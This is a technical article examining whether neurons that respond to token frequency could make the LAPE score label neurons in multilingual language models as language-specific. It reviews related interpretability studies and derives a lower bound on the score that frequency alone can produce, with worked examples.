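# Token-frequency neurons as a confound in entropy-based language-selectivity scores

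## How a neuron comes to be called language-specific, and why token frequency matters

A multilingual language model processes and generates text in many languages with one set of parameters. Researchers have looked for parts of these models, often single neurons, that serve one language more than the others. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score commonly used for this search, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). A neuron that fires mostly on text in one or two languages gets a low score, and the neurons with the lowest scores are labeled "language-specific".

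A neuron is labelled language-specific based on when it fires, which doesn't establish why it fires. It may respond to the language of the text or to rare tokens, and in most models' training data nearly all tokens outside English are rare.

### Tokens, and why most of them are rare

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, or a single character or byte. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compares ten tokenizers with vocabularies of about 32,000 to 200,000 tokens.

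Most current tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding or a variant of it. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. Churchill and Skiena work through the string "she_shakes_shoes", where the underscore stands for a space. The first merge joins "s" and "h", the second joins the space to "sh", and the third joins "e" and "s". These merges turn the sixteen characters into nine tokens: sh, e, _sh, a, k, es, _sh, o, es.

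The merges depend on the sample, which is usually mostly English. Common English words therefore become single tokens, while words in many other languages stay split into fragments. Churchill and Skiena counted the tokens in 997 sentences and their translations. With the Llama 3 tokenizer, Vietnamese sentences took 1.40 times as many tokens as their English counterparts, Hindi 2.56 times and Bengali 5.85 times.

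In any language, a few tokens make up much of the text. Word counts in large bodies of text roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, found that repeated merging pushes token frequencies towards the same law, which fits worst at the very top and bottom of the ranking. If the law held exactly for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the hundred most common tokens would make up about 43% of all text and the rarer half of the vocabulary less than 6%.

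Token frequency here means how often a token occurs in the model's whole training corpus, across all languages. Pooling the languages matters because their shares are so unequal. Tang and colleagues did much of their work on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the language shares of the model's training data as 89.70% English, 0.16% French, 0.13% each for Chinese and Spanish, 0.10% Japanese, 0.08% Vietnamese and 0.03% Indonesian. The corpus has about 3,000 times as much English as Indonesian, so a word that Indonesian speakers use every day can still be rare in it.

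Newer models also appear to be trained mostly on English. Their developers seldom publish the share of each language in the training data, so Takase and Honda (2026) estimated these shares in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*. They had each model generate 100,000 sequences from an empty prompt and identified the language of each one. They estimate that English makes up 92.3% of the training data for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Qwen 3. For Llama 2, whose true shares are public, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the published one.

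Text in languages with little training data (low-resource languages) thus tends to be split into more tokens, and, as *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) notes, the model sees those tokens far less often in training. But a rare Indonesian word may be split into short Latin-letter fragments that also appear in English, in which case its tokens are common. The size of a language alone therefore does not determine how rare its tokens are, and their frequency has to be counted for each model and tokenizer.

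### Neurons and activations

The models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and revise it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the surrounding text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length.

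In this literature, a neuron is one entry of that longer hidden vector, and its activation is the entry's value on a given token. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 2.29 million in the 70-billion-parameter version. Llama models also multiply each entry by a second, separately computed number, which acts as a kind of gate. Tang and colleagues ignore that product and count a neuron as active on a token if the output of the non-linear function is above zero.

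This records only whether each activation is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activations are above zero about 25% of the time, averaged over neurons and seven languages, and argues that counting them this way discards useful information. For example, a neuron can be positive on every token but take clearly higher values in one language, and the count would not show the difference. The paper still uses LAPE as a baseline, on Tang and colleagues' seven languages, so the score remains a standard point of comparison two years later.

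The definition allows a neuron to respond to more than one property of its input. That input is a vector containing information about the token itself, the script, the neighbouring words and the topic, any of which can push the activation above zero.

### The score, step by step

Tang and colleagues' procedure goes as follows.

1. Run text in each language through the model, one language at a time. They used Wikipedia articles, 100 million tokens per language, in English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese.
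2. For each neuron and each language $k$, compute the activation probability $p_k$: the share of that language's tokens on which the neuron is active.
3. Divide each of the neuron's activation probabilities by their sum, so that the results add up to one: $q_k = p_k / \sum_j p_j$.
4. Take the entropy of these scaled values: $\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$.
5. Apply an activity floor, which removes neurons that are rarely active in any language. The floor is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, and a neuron has to exceed it in at least one language. In the largest Llama 2 model it came to 0.515.
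6. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, and assign each one to every language in which its activation probability exceeds the floor.

The list above follows the order in *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025), which applied LAPE to 21 languages and puts the floor before the 1% cut. Tang and colleagues describe the cut first.

Entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced into the theory of communication, measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. It is zero when one language has the whole share and highest when all languages have the same share. With seven languages the maximum is ln 7, or about 1.95. (Another base for the logarithm would rescale every score and leave the ranking alone.)

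A neuron that is active on 60% of the tokens in one language and on 1% in each of the other six has activation probabilities that sum to 0.66. After scaling, the first language has a share of 0.60/0.66, about 0.909, and each of the others has 0.01/0.66, about 0.015. The first language contributes 0.909 × 0.095, or about 0.087, to the entropy, and the other six together contribute about 0.381, so the score is 0.47, close to the bottom of the range. A neuron that is active equally often in all seven languages has a share of 1/7 in each and scores the maximum of 1.95, whether it is active on 60% of tokens or on 2%.

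The scaling in step 3 removes the overall level of activity, so a neuron active on 6% of tokens in one language and 0.1% in the others also scores 0.47. The activity floor is meant to exclude such cases. A neuron active in several languages can also have a low score. For example, one that is active equally often in two languages and never in the other five scores ln 2, about 0.69. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that neurons shared by several languages still count as specific to those languages if their scores are low enough.

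### Language or rarity?

A confound is a factor that varies with the one under study and also affects the measurement, so the effects of the two can be mistaken for each other. For example, *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that tokenizer choice matters more for languages with less training data. But the writing system also varies with the amount of data, and the paper calls the two effects "confounded".

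With LAPE, the factor under study is the language of the text, and token frequency is a possible confound. Suppose a neuron responds only to how rare a token is. If the seven text samples contained the same mix of common and rare tokens, this neuron would be active equally often in all of them and would score ln 7, the maximum entropy. In practice the mixes differ, so the neuron is active more often in languages whose tokens are rarer. This makes the scaled shares uneven and lowers the entropy, so the neuron looks more selective for particular languages than it is. Whether the score falls far enough to reach the lowest 1% depends on how much the mixes differ and how sharply the neuron responds to rarity.

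Researchers have found neurons with some sensitivity to token frequency. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies "token frequency neurons" in a model's last layer, and *Distributed Specialization* (2025) describes neurons with an outsized influence on the prediction of rare tokens. Neither finding shows that LAPE selects such neurons, but they make it reasonable to ask whether any neuron with a low score responds to the language or to how rare the language's tokens are.

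Whether these neurons respond to a particular language or to rare tokens in general affects what researchers can conclude about how models organise languages. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English-specific neurons in the largest Llama 2 model, against roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other six languages, and suggested that English, as the dominant language, needs fewer neurons of its own. Gurgurov and colleagues found higher counts for Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan than for languages in Latin script, and inferred that "orthographic complexity requires dedicated, non-transferable neural specialization". If many of those neurons respond to rare tokens in general, the counts reflect the make-up of the training data more than separate machinery for each language. Such neurons might still be useful to the model, and switching them off might still hurt its performance in the language in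 question, but "Hindi neuron" would be the wrong name for them.

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) similarly criticize activation-based methods because they "conflate language preference with functional importance": a neuron can be active on a language without the model depending on it for that language. Token frequency raises a more basic doubt about whether the neuron has a language preference at all.

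No published study appears to have measured what share of the neurons that LAPE selects are sensitive to token frequency, so the evidence is indirect. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They altered the text and repeated the selection, both for single neurons and for features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activations. When they rewrote non-Latin languages in Latin letters, which keeps the words and their order but replaces the tokens, most of the selection changed. The Jaccard similarity between the old and new sets (the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union) was typically below 0.3. When they shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the tokens and their frequencies but destroys the word order, much of the selection stayed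 the same. The similarity was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai.

So the selected neurons depend heavily on which tokens appear and much less on their order, which counts against grammar as the main trigger. This does not separate the effect of script from that of frequency, because writing a Hindi sentence in Latin letters changes both its script and how common its tokens are. A frequency explanation also requires the change in frequency to be large, and Verma and colleagues' comparison does not establish whether it is.

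*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) reports a similarly ambiguous result from applying LAPE to ParsBERT, a model built for Persian. Japanese-specific neurons dominated in almost every layer, Hindi and Russian had a moderate number, and English, French, German and Turkish had very few or none. The paper interprets this as the model allocating many specialised neurons to Japanese tokens, which would be a strange use of capacity for a Persian model. Neurons that respond to unfamiliar tokens could produce the same pattern, and so could neurons that respond to script. The four languages with the fewest specific neurons all use the Latin alphabet, and a neuron equally active on all four could not score below ln 4, about 1.39. No other language tested uses Japanese characters, so a neuron that fires on them could score lower.

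## Identifying neurons that respond to token frequency

Researchers describe three kinds of neurons as frequency-sensitive. A frequency-tracking neuron's activation rises or falls with the frequency of the input token. A token frequency neuron's output moves the model's predictions towards or away from the overall token frequency distribution. Removing a rare-token neuron disproportionately changes the loss on rare tokens. A neuron can have any one of these properties without the others.

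The properties also concern different tokens. At each position, a language model reads one token and predicts the next. In "the quorum", it reads the common token "the" and has to predict the rare token "quorum". Frequency tracking describes how a neuron responds to "the", while the other two definitions concern the prediction of the next token.

### Activation that tracks the token being read

There is no standard test for frequency-tracking neurons. A procedure that suits LAPE could go like this:

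1. Count how often each token occurs in the model's training corpus, using the model's own tokenizer. If the corpus is not public, use a similar one.
2. Sort the vocabulary into frequency bands on a logarithmic scale.
3. Run text in a single language through the model. For each neuron, compute the share of each band's tokens on which its activation is above zero.
4. Check whether that share rises or falls from the common bands to the rare ones, comparing tokens that are otherwise alike.

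Comparing frequency bands within one language rules out differences between languages as the cause of any difference between bands. Step 3 counts activations above zero to match LAPE, so it misses neurons whose activations are always positive but larger on rare tokens.

Step 4 is harder than it looks because rare tokens also tend to be longer and more often capitalised than common ones. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, dealt with this in Pythia, a family of open models whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. Their frequency bands each span a factor of about 3.5. They kept only lowercase whole words and matched word lengths across bands, which left 703 tokens in each of four bands. They also dropped every token containing characters other than unaccented Latin letters. A multilingual version would need to put those tokens back and match them within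 each script.

There is good evidence that neurons have access to the current token's frequency. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits linear regressions that predict the token's log training frequency from a model's activation vector, and tests them on articles not used for fitting. The regressions explain about 94% of the variance in GPT-2, and 92% and 93% in two Pythia models. The vector's length explains almost none of this variance. Like these regressions, a neuron starts with a weighted sum of its input vector's entries, so a single neuron could in principle compute something close to log frequency.

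That doesn't show that training produces such neurons. Some attention heads do seem to use information about token frequency. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examines a term that acts as a head's built-in preference for attending to particular tokens. In one head, this term has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so the head favours rare tokens. In another, the correlation is −0.31.

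There is less evidence for single neurons. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to fragments of words and is inhibited by complete content words. Text in low-resource languages contains more fragments, so this neuron might fire more often there without responding to rarity. The same paper finds five neurons that are often active together and make words such as "the" and "and" more likely in the output. This effect on the output doesn't show what each neuron responds to, even though they often fire together.

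No published count of frequency-tracking neurons in a multilingual model appears to exist.

### Output that moves predictions along the frequency direction

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, introduced token frequency neurons. Their definition depends on how a model turns its last layer's output into a prediction. LayerNorm, a normalisation step, rescales this output vector. The unembedding matrix then converts it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

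When a model is uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to give each token a probability close to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues compared token frequencies in the Pile with the predictions of Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million parameters. The less confident the model was, the closer its output came to the frequency distribution. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

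They then looked for neurons that control this distance. The first ingredient is a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary $V$, the token's log frequency minus the average log frequency:

$$v_i = \log p_i - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V} \log p_j$$

Subtracting the average from $v$ does not affect the predictions, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Adding $c$ times $v$ to the logits multiplies each token's probability by $p_i^c$, where $p_i$ is the token's frequency, before the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With $c = 0.5$, if one token is 100 times as common as another, the ratio of their probabilities increases by a factor of 10. A negative $c$ favours rare tokens.

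The second ingredient is ablation. The researchers replaced one neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text and recomputed the logits. Call the original logits $l$ and the new ones $l'$. The neuron's total effect is the average absolute change in the loss, where the loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(l) - \mathcal{L}(l')\big|$$

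This covers everything the neuron does to the output. To take out the part that involves frequency, they adjusted the new logits so that their component along $v$ went back to its original value:

$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{l \cdot v - l' \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

The change in loss that remains is what they call the direct effect:

$$\text{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\mathcal{L}(l) - \mathcal{L}(\tilde{l})\big|$$

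A neuron's direct effect is the part of its total effect that does not pass through the frequency direction, so a token frequency neuron has a large total effect and a much smaller direct effect.

For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with frequencies in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1, then $v$ is proportional to (1, 0, −1). Suppose that ablating a neuron changes the three logits by −0.6, +0.3 and +0.2. The component of this change along $v$ is (−0.4, 0, +0.4), a shift from the most common token to the rarest. The adjustment restores that component, leaving a change of (−0.2, +0.3, −0.2), which has no component along the frequency direction $v$. The direct effect is the change in loss caused by this remainder.

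Stolfo and colleagues ran the ablations on text from C4, a large collection of English web pages, using 100 sequences of 256 tokens for Pythia 410M. In the last layer, they found neurons whose effect depended substantially on the frequency direction. Ablating these neurons also considerably changed the KL divergence from the frequency distribution. For five neurons they examined more closely, ablation affected the loss less when they held the frequency component fixed. They also found token frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

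For Llama 2 7B, the paper reports only entropy neurons, which change the output's confidence while barely changing the ranking of the tokens. So it does not establish that Llama 2, the model used in much of the LAPE work, has token frequency neurons.

When neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M (the last layer, counting from zero) becomes more active, the model's output moves closer to the token frequency distribution and becomes less confident. This is surprising because the neuron's output weights suppress common tokens and promote rare ones.

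This happens because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. If commas make up 4% of all tokens and the model gives the comma a probability of 10%, moving towards the frequency distribution means lowering the comma's probability. Whether a neuron brings the output closer to that distribution therefore depends on the current output as well as on which way the neuron's weights point along the frequency direction.

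In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a vector $d$ in every model family they examined (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia) that, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, approximately reproduces the log frequencies of the tokens. They found it with a least-squares fit that needs only the matrix and the token counts. The amount of $d$ in the final vector, which they write as $\lambda$, acts as an exponent on token frequency, much like $c$ above. On their account, a neuron, attention head or any other component influences the model's reliance on token frequency exactly to the extent that it writes along $d$.

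This would make candidates much easier to find, because a researcher could compare each neuron's output weights with $d$ before ablating anything. The researcher would still need to check the sign in each model. In Llama 3.2 3B, raising $\lambda$ moved the output steadily towards the frequency distribution, whereas neuron 23.417 in Pythia moves the output that way by pushing against common tokens. The papers define their directions slightly differently and use different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither result can replace the other.

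The fit also excludes about the rarest 30% of each vocabulary, because the counts for those tokens are unreliable. The counts come from the Pile, which is mostly English, so the excluded tokens probably include many from low-resource languages.

### Influence on the loss for rare tokens

In the main work on rare-token neurons, *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) adapted Stolfo and colleagues' ablation to find which neurons matter most when the next token is rare. They took 25,088 tokens from C4, replaced the activation of each last-layer neuron with its average, and recorded the average absolute change in loss on the rare tokens. They did this for several Pythia and GPT-2 models and ranked the neurons by the size of the change.

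The ranking has three parts when plotted on logarithmic axes. The top 1.7% of neurons form what the paper calls a plateau, with more influence than the rest of the curve would predict. In a layer of about 4,000 neurons, such as the last one in Pythia 410M, that would be roughly 70. Below the plateau, influence falls with rank along a straight line, as in a power law. For the remaining 87.4% of neurons, it drops faster and soon becomes negligible. The plateau is absent early in training and grows as training continues.

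Two follow-ups use the same kind of ablation. *Distributed Specialization*, by the same three researchers, covers larger models of both families, up to 2.8 billion parameters. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, covers GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Both report that the plateau disappears when they rank neurons by their influence on common tokens, where the curve is a plain power law. The papers draw the line between rare and common in different places:

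| Paper | Tokens that count as rare | Size of the plateau | Do the neurons form a group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emergent Specialization* | Below the 50th percentile of frequency, correctly spelled English words only | 1.7% of neurons | Average correlation between activations 0.004 to 0.052, against −0.007 to 0.017 for random neurons |
| *Distributed Specialization* | Below the 15th percentile, after removing the very rarest tokens | About 1% | Modularity 0.27 to 0.39, against 0.15 to 0.19 |
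| *No Clustering, No Routing* | Below the 50th percentile; the appendix instead gives fewer than 100 occurrences | Top 15 to 20 neurons | Modularity 0.03 to 0.11, against 0.04 to 0.09 |

Modularity measures how strongly a network divides into clusters whose members are more closely linked to each other than to the rest of the network. Here the links are similarities between neurons' activations, so a cluster is a set of neurons that activate similarly.

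Both follow-ups conclude that rare-token neurons are scattered through the layer and do not form a separate module, but the evidence is mixed. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, the plateau neurons are no more modular than random ones. In *Distributed Specialization*, they are more modular than random ones in all five models tested, though the difference is statistically significant in only one. Five differences in the same direction are weak support for the claim that there is no clustering. One paper measures similarity by correlation and the other by mutual information, which may explain some of the disagreement.

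The evidence that these neurons fire together is also weak. The main text of *Emergent Specialization* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the activations of rare-token neurons, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But the correlations in its appendix are all close to zero, and in GPT-2 Large the neurons that boost rare tokens are less correlated than the random group. Cosine similarity does not subtract each neuron's average activation, so it can be high simply because the neurons have high averages. *Distributed Specialization* offers somewhat better support, since the activations of rare-token neurons vary along fewer independent dimensions than those of random neurons in every model.

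The treatment of very rare tokens matters more for multilingual models. *Distributed Specialization* discards tokens below the "elbow" of the frequency curve, where it bends sharply, because they behaved inconsistently across analyses. In a mostly English corpus, many tokens from low-resource languages could well fall below the elbow. The spelling filter in *Emergent Specialization* removes most tokens from these languages. Both choices are reasonable for studying rare English words, but they leave out the tokens that matter most for LAPE.

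The top neurons may also not be specialists. The papers compare the shapes of two rankings, one for rare tokens and one for common tokens, but the same neurons could be near the top of both. A neuron that adjusts confidence in general may affect the loss more on rare tokens because models are wrong about them more often. Entropy neurons do something like this. For example, Stolfo and colleagues describe one in GPT-2 Small that limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. A stricter test would compute each neuron's influence on rare and common tokens separately and select neurons with an unusually high ratio of rare-token to common-token influence.

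Bayat Makou and colleagues show why such a cross-check is worthwhile. They used their frequency bands to study circuits, which are sets of components and connections that suffice for a particular task. Here the task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, with all the words drawn from one band. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped in the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They call this apparent specialisation "phantom specialization". They did not test individual neurons, so rare-token neurons may still exist, but a structural difference between rare and common tokens is not enough to show that they do.

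### Which of these properties affects LAPE

LAPE is calculated from activation probabilities, which depend on a neuron's input. The calculation does not include the neuron's output weights or its influence on the loss. Two neurons in the same layer with identical input weights fire on the same tokens and so get the same score, even if one pushes predictions towards common tokens and the other pushes them away.

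A token frequency neuron could still get a low score for another reason. If it fires when the model is uncertain, and the model is less certain in languages that are rare in its training data, it will fire more often in those languages. The cause would then be the model's uncertainty, not the rarity of the input tokens. *The Direction of Ignorance* separates the two. In ordinary English passages, reliance on token frequency falls as the context grows. In Llama 3.2 1B, reliance stayed high throughout when the researchers shuffled the tokens of each passage, which keeps every token and its frequency. Reliance on token frequency therefore depends mainly on how informative the context is.

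A rare-token neuron doesn't necessarily have a low LAPE either. Ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average, so the neuron has a large influence if its activation varies a lot and that variation affects the prediction. The activation could still be above zero on every token in every language, which would give the neuron the maximum LAPE.

The two properties may well occur together. In text from a low-resource language, a rare token often follows another rare token, so a neuron that helps to predict rare tokens may also fire on many of them. This overlap makes the properties harder to tell apart, so a study that finds one of them still has to measure how activation varies with the frequency of the token read.

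### Where the neurons are

The studies of token-frequency neurons and rare-token neurons all examine the last layer, because its output goes almost directly into the prediction, which makes its effects easier to isolate. Most of the neurons that LAPE selects are in earlier layers.

In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer but only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. The counts then rise again, to more than 1,000 in each of the last four layers. A neuron is counted once for every language it belongs to. By these counts, the second layer holds about 20% of the model's total and the last layer about 5%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the first layer holds about 23% and the last about 4%.

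The last layer of Llama 2 holds only about 5% of the neurons LAPE selects, so token frequency neurons in that layer could account for at most that share. In BLOOM, an open model trained on a more balanced mix of languages, the last of the 30 layers holds about 30% of the selected neurons, and the first 20 layers together hold about 1%. The studies of the last layer are therefore more relevant to BLOOM, though none of them examined it.

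The lower layers look more promising for frequency tracking. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) measured how much each layer changes a token's vector. In the lower layers of the language model it studied, the change depended on the token's frequency, and this dependence faded towards the top. The paper suggests that the current token's frequency matters less in the top layers because they are predicting the next token. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) found a similar pattern in three models. It scored how unusual each token's vector was for its layer, and the scores correlated strongly with log frequency in the lower layers and less strongly in the higher ones.

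Both results concern whole vectors, so they are only a rough guide to single neurons. They are consistent with frequency explaining the concentration of selected neurons in Llama 2's first two layers, but that concentration could equally come from neurons that recognise particular characters or word fragments. They do little to explain BLOOM, where nearly all the selected neurons are close to the top. Tang and colleagues explain the pattern in Llama 2 without referring to frequency. In their account, the bottom layers bring different languages into a shared representation, and the top layers turn that representation back into each language's vocabulary.

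None of the studies of token frequency neurons or rare-token neurons used multilingual text. They ran their ablations on English web pages, in models trained mainly on English. In English text, a rare token is typically part of an unusual word in an otherwise ordinary sentence. In Indonesian text, the rare tokens can include everyday words, and the tokens around them may be just as rare. No one appears to have tested whether a neuron that responds to rare tokens in English also responds to common Indonesian words.

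## Calculating how much selectivity token frequency alone can produce

We can calculate how far token frequency alone can lower a neuron's LAPE from the definition of LAPE. No published paper appears to contain this calculation, so the derivation below is original, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

### From frequency bands to activation probabilities

Sort the vocabulary into frequency bands. Let $w_k(b)$ be the share of language $k$'s tokens that fall in band $b$, and let $g(b)$ be the share of the tokens in that band on which the neuron is active. The derivation needs one assumption, that $g(b)$ is the same in every language. A rare Japanese token and a rare French token then have the same chance of activating the neuron, and its activation probability in language $k$ is

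$$p_k = \sum_b g(b)\, w_k(b)$$

The language affects this sum only through its mix of common and rare tokens. If two languages have the same mix, the neuron must therefore have the same activation probability in both, regardless of how it responds to frequency.

Few real neurons will meet the assumption exactly, because their input also carries information about the script and the context. The formula describes the extreme case of a neuron with no information about language.

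Suppose that there are seven languages and only two bands, "rare" and "other". In six of the languages, 5% of tokens are rare. In the seventh, a low-resource language, 60% are. The neuron is active on 90% of rare tokens and on 2% of the others. Its activation probabilities are:

- in each of the six languages, 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.064
- in the seventh, 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.548

These add up to 0.932, so the seventh language has a scaled share of 0.588 and each of the others has 0.069. The entropy is about 1.42, compared with a maximum of 1.95. A neuron equally active in four languages and silent in the other three would score about the same (1.39). The neuron from the first worked example, active on 60% of one language's tokens and 1% of the rest, scored 0.47, which is 1.48 below the maximum. Frequency alone produces a little over a third of that drop.

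In the seventh language only, this neuron would clear the activity floor of 0.515 that Tang and colleagues used for the largest Llama 2 model. If its score of 1.42 were low enough to rank in the bottom 1%, LAPE would label it specific to that language. However, it would clear the floor only narrowly. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports floors of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, and the neuron would fall below the second.

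To look selective, a frequency-tracking neuron also has to be nearly inactive on common tokens. If the neuron were active on 25% of the more common tokens instead of 2%, its activation probabilities would be about 0.28 and 0.64 and its score would rise to 1.89.

### The lowest score that frequency can explain

The example fixes one particular response to frequency. A more useful result would cover every possible response, and the concavity of entropy provides one.

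For each band, work out how it is distributed over the languages when every language contributes the same amount of text:

$$r_b(k) = \frac{w_k(b)}{W_b}, \qquad W_b = \sum_j w_j(b)$$

The neuron's scaled activation probabilities are then a weighted average of these distributions:

$$q_k = \sum_b \pi_b\, r_b(k), \qquad \pi_b = \frac{g(b)\,W_b}{\sum_c g(c)\,W_c}$$

The weights $\pi_b$ are never negative and add up to one. Because entropy (written $H$) is concave, an average of several distributions has at least as much entropy as the same average of their separate entropies. That average in turn cannot be lower than its smallest member, so

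$$\text{LAPE} = H(q) \;\ge\; \sum_b \pi_b\, H(r_b) \;\ge\; \min_b H(r_b)$$

In the example, the seventh language has two thirds of the rare band (0.60 out of 0.90) and each of the others has one eighteenth, which gives an entropy of 1.23. The other band is spread much more evenly and has an entropy of 1.92. On these languages and with these two bands, a neuron that tracks only frequency therefore cannot score below 1.23, and it scores exactly 1.23 if it is active only on rare tokens. A lower score must have another cause, such as a response to script, to particular tokens, to the language itself, or to differences in frequency within a band.

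With one unusual language among seven, the bound depends only on how many times as common a band is in that language as in each of the others. Writing this ratio as $R$, the entropy is $\ln(R+6) - \frac{R \ln R}{R+6}$:

| Ratio $R$ | Lowest possible LAPE |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 1.67 |
| 12 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.32 |

For frequency alone to produce a score of 0.47, some band would have to be 60 times as common in one language as in the other six.

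The bound can only rule out a frequency explanation. A score above it is compatible with that explanation but doesn't support it, because a neuron that really responds to one language and sometimes fires on others can also score 1.4.

Comparing languages in pairs gives a stricter test. The formula implies that $p_j / p_k$ can't exceed the largest value of $w_j(b)/w_k(b)$ across bands, which is 12 in the example. Suppose a neuron is active on 50% of Hindi tokens and 2% of Bengali tokens, and no band is more than 12 times as common in Hindi as in Bengali. The neuron's ratio is 25, so frequency can't fully explain its selectivity, even if its LAPE is above the bound. This test is most informative for two low-resource languages with similar mixes.

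### Choosing the width of the bands

The bound holds for a given set of bands, and narrower bands can lower it but not raise it. Merging two bands averages their distributions over languages, so the merged band has at least as much entropy as the lower-entropy band.

For example, split the rare band in two. Of the 5% in each of the six languages, 4% are moderately rare and 1% very rare. Of the 60% in the seventh, 20% are moderately rare and 40% very rare. The very rare band is now 40 times as common in the seventh language, and the bound falls from 1.23 to 0.62. (A neuron active only on very rare tokens would reach at most 40% of the tokens in any language, too few for a floor of 0.515. Among purely frequency-tracking neurons that do clear that floor, the lowest score would be about 1.09.)

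If the splitting continues until each band holds a single token, the bound becomes useless. A Japanese character that occurs in none of the other languages has an entropy of zero, so the bound is zero and every neuron satisfies it. With bands this narrow, $g$ can be any function of the token, and a neuron that recognises Japanese characters would count as responding to frequency.

The width of the bands is therefore an assumption about how finely a neuron can distinguish frequencies. Bands that each span a factor of about three seem a sensible starting point, close to the 3.5 that Bayat Makou and colleagues used in their study of circuits. Nothing published appears to establish how sharply single neurons respond, so reporting the bound at several widths would be safer. Each band should also contain many different tokens. A band of very common tokens may hold only a handful, and if they all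 belong to one language, the bound becomes uninformative there too.

### What changes the result

Each row below changes one thing about the worked example. The fourth column gives the bound, which covers every possible response to frequency.

| Case | Activation probabilities | LAPE | Bound | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.548 in one language, 0.064 in six | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.95 |
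| Two languages with 60% rare tokens | 0.548 in two, 0.064 in five | 1.43 | 1.31 | 1.95 |
| Six languages with 60% rare tokens | 0.548 in six, 0.064 in one | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.95 |
| Neuron active on 2% of rare and 90% of other tokens | 0.372 in one, 0.856 in six | 1.92 | 1.23 | 1.95 |
| Same mix in every language | equal in all seven | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Three languages, one with 60% rare tokens | 0.548 in one, 0.064 in two | 0.62 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
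| Twenty-one languages, one with 60% rare tokens | 0.548 in one, 0.064 in twenty | 2.71 | 2.53 | 3.04 |

Adding a second low-resource language barely changes the score, but the neuron now exceeds the floor in both languages and would be labeled specific to both. As more low-resource languages are added, the neuron looks steadily less selective.

Llama 2 may be closer to the third row than to the first. The six non-English languages in Tang and colleagues' set each make up a tiny share of Llama 2's training data. If those six had similar mixes of common and rare tokens, a neuron that fires on rare tokens would fire in all of them and score about 1.85. Frequency could then explain very little of what LAPE selects. It could produce neurons that seem specific to Japanese or Vietnamese alone only if the mixes differed a great deal among the six, which depends on the tokenizer.

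A neuron that prefers common tokens has a high score even though it is much less active in the low-resource language. LAPE falls sharply when a neuron is active in only a few languages, but hardly at all when it is inactive in only a few. A neuron that is inactive in one of seven languages and equally active in the rest scores ln 6, or 1.79. If English is the only language with mostly common tokens, a neuron that prefers common tokens still scores 1.89, because 40% of the tokens in the other six languages are common.

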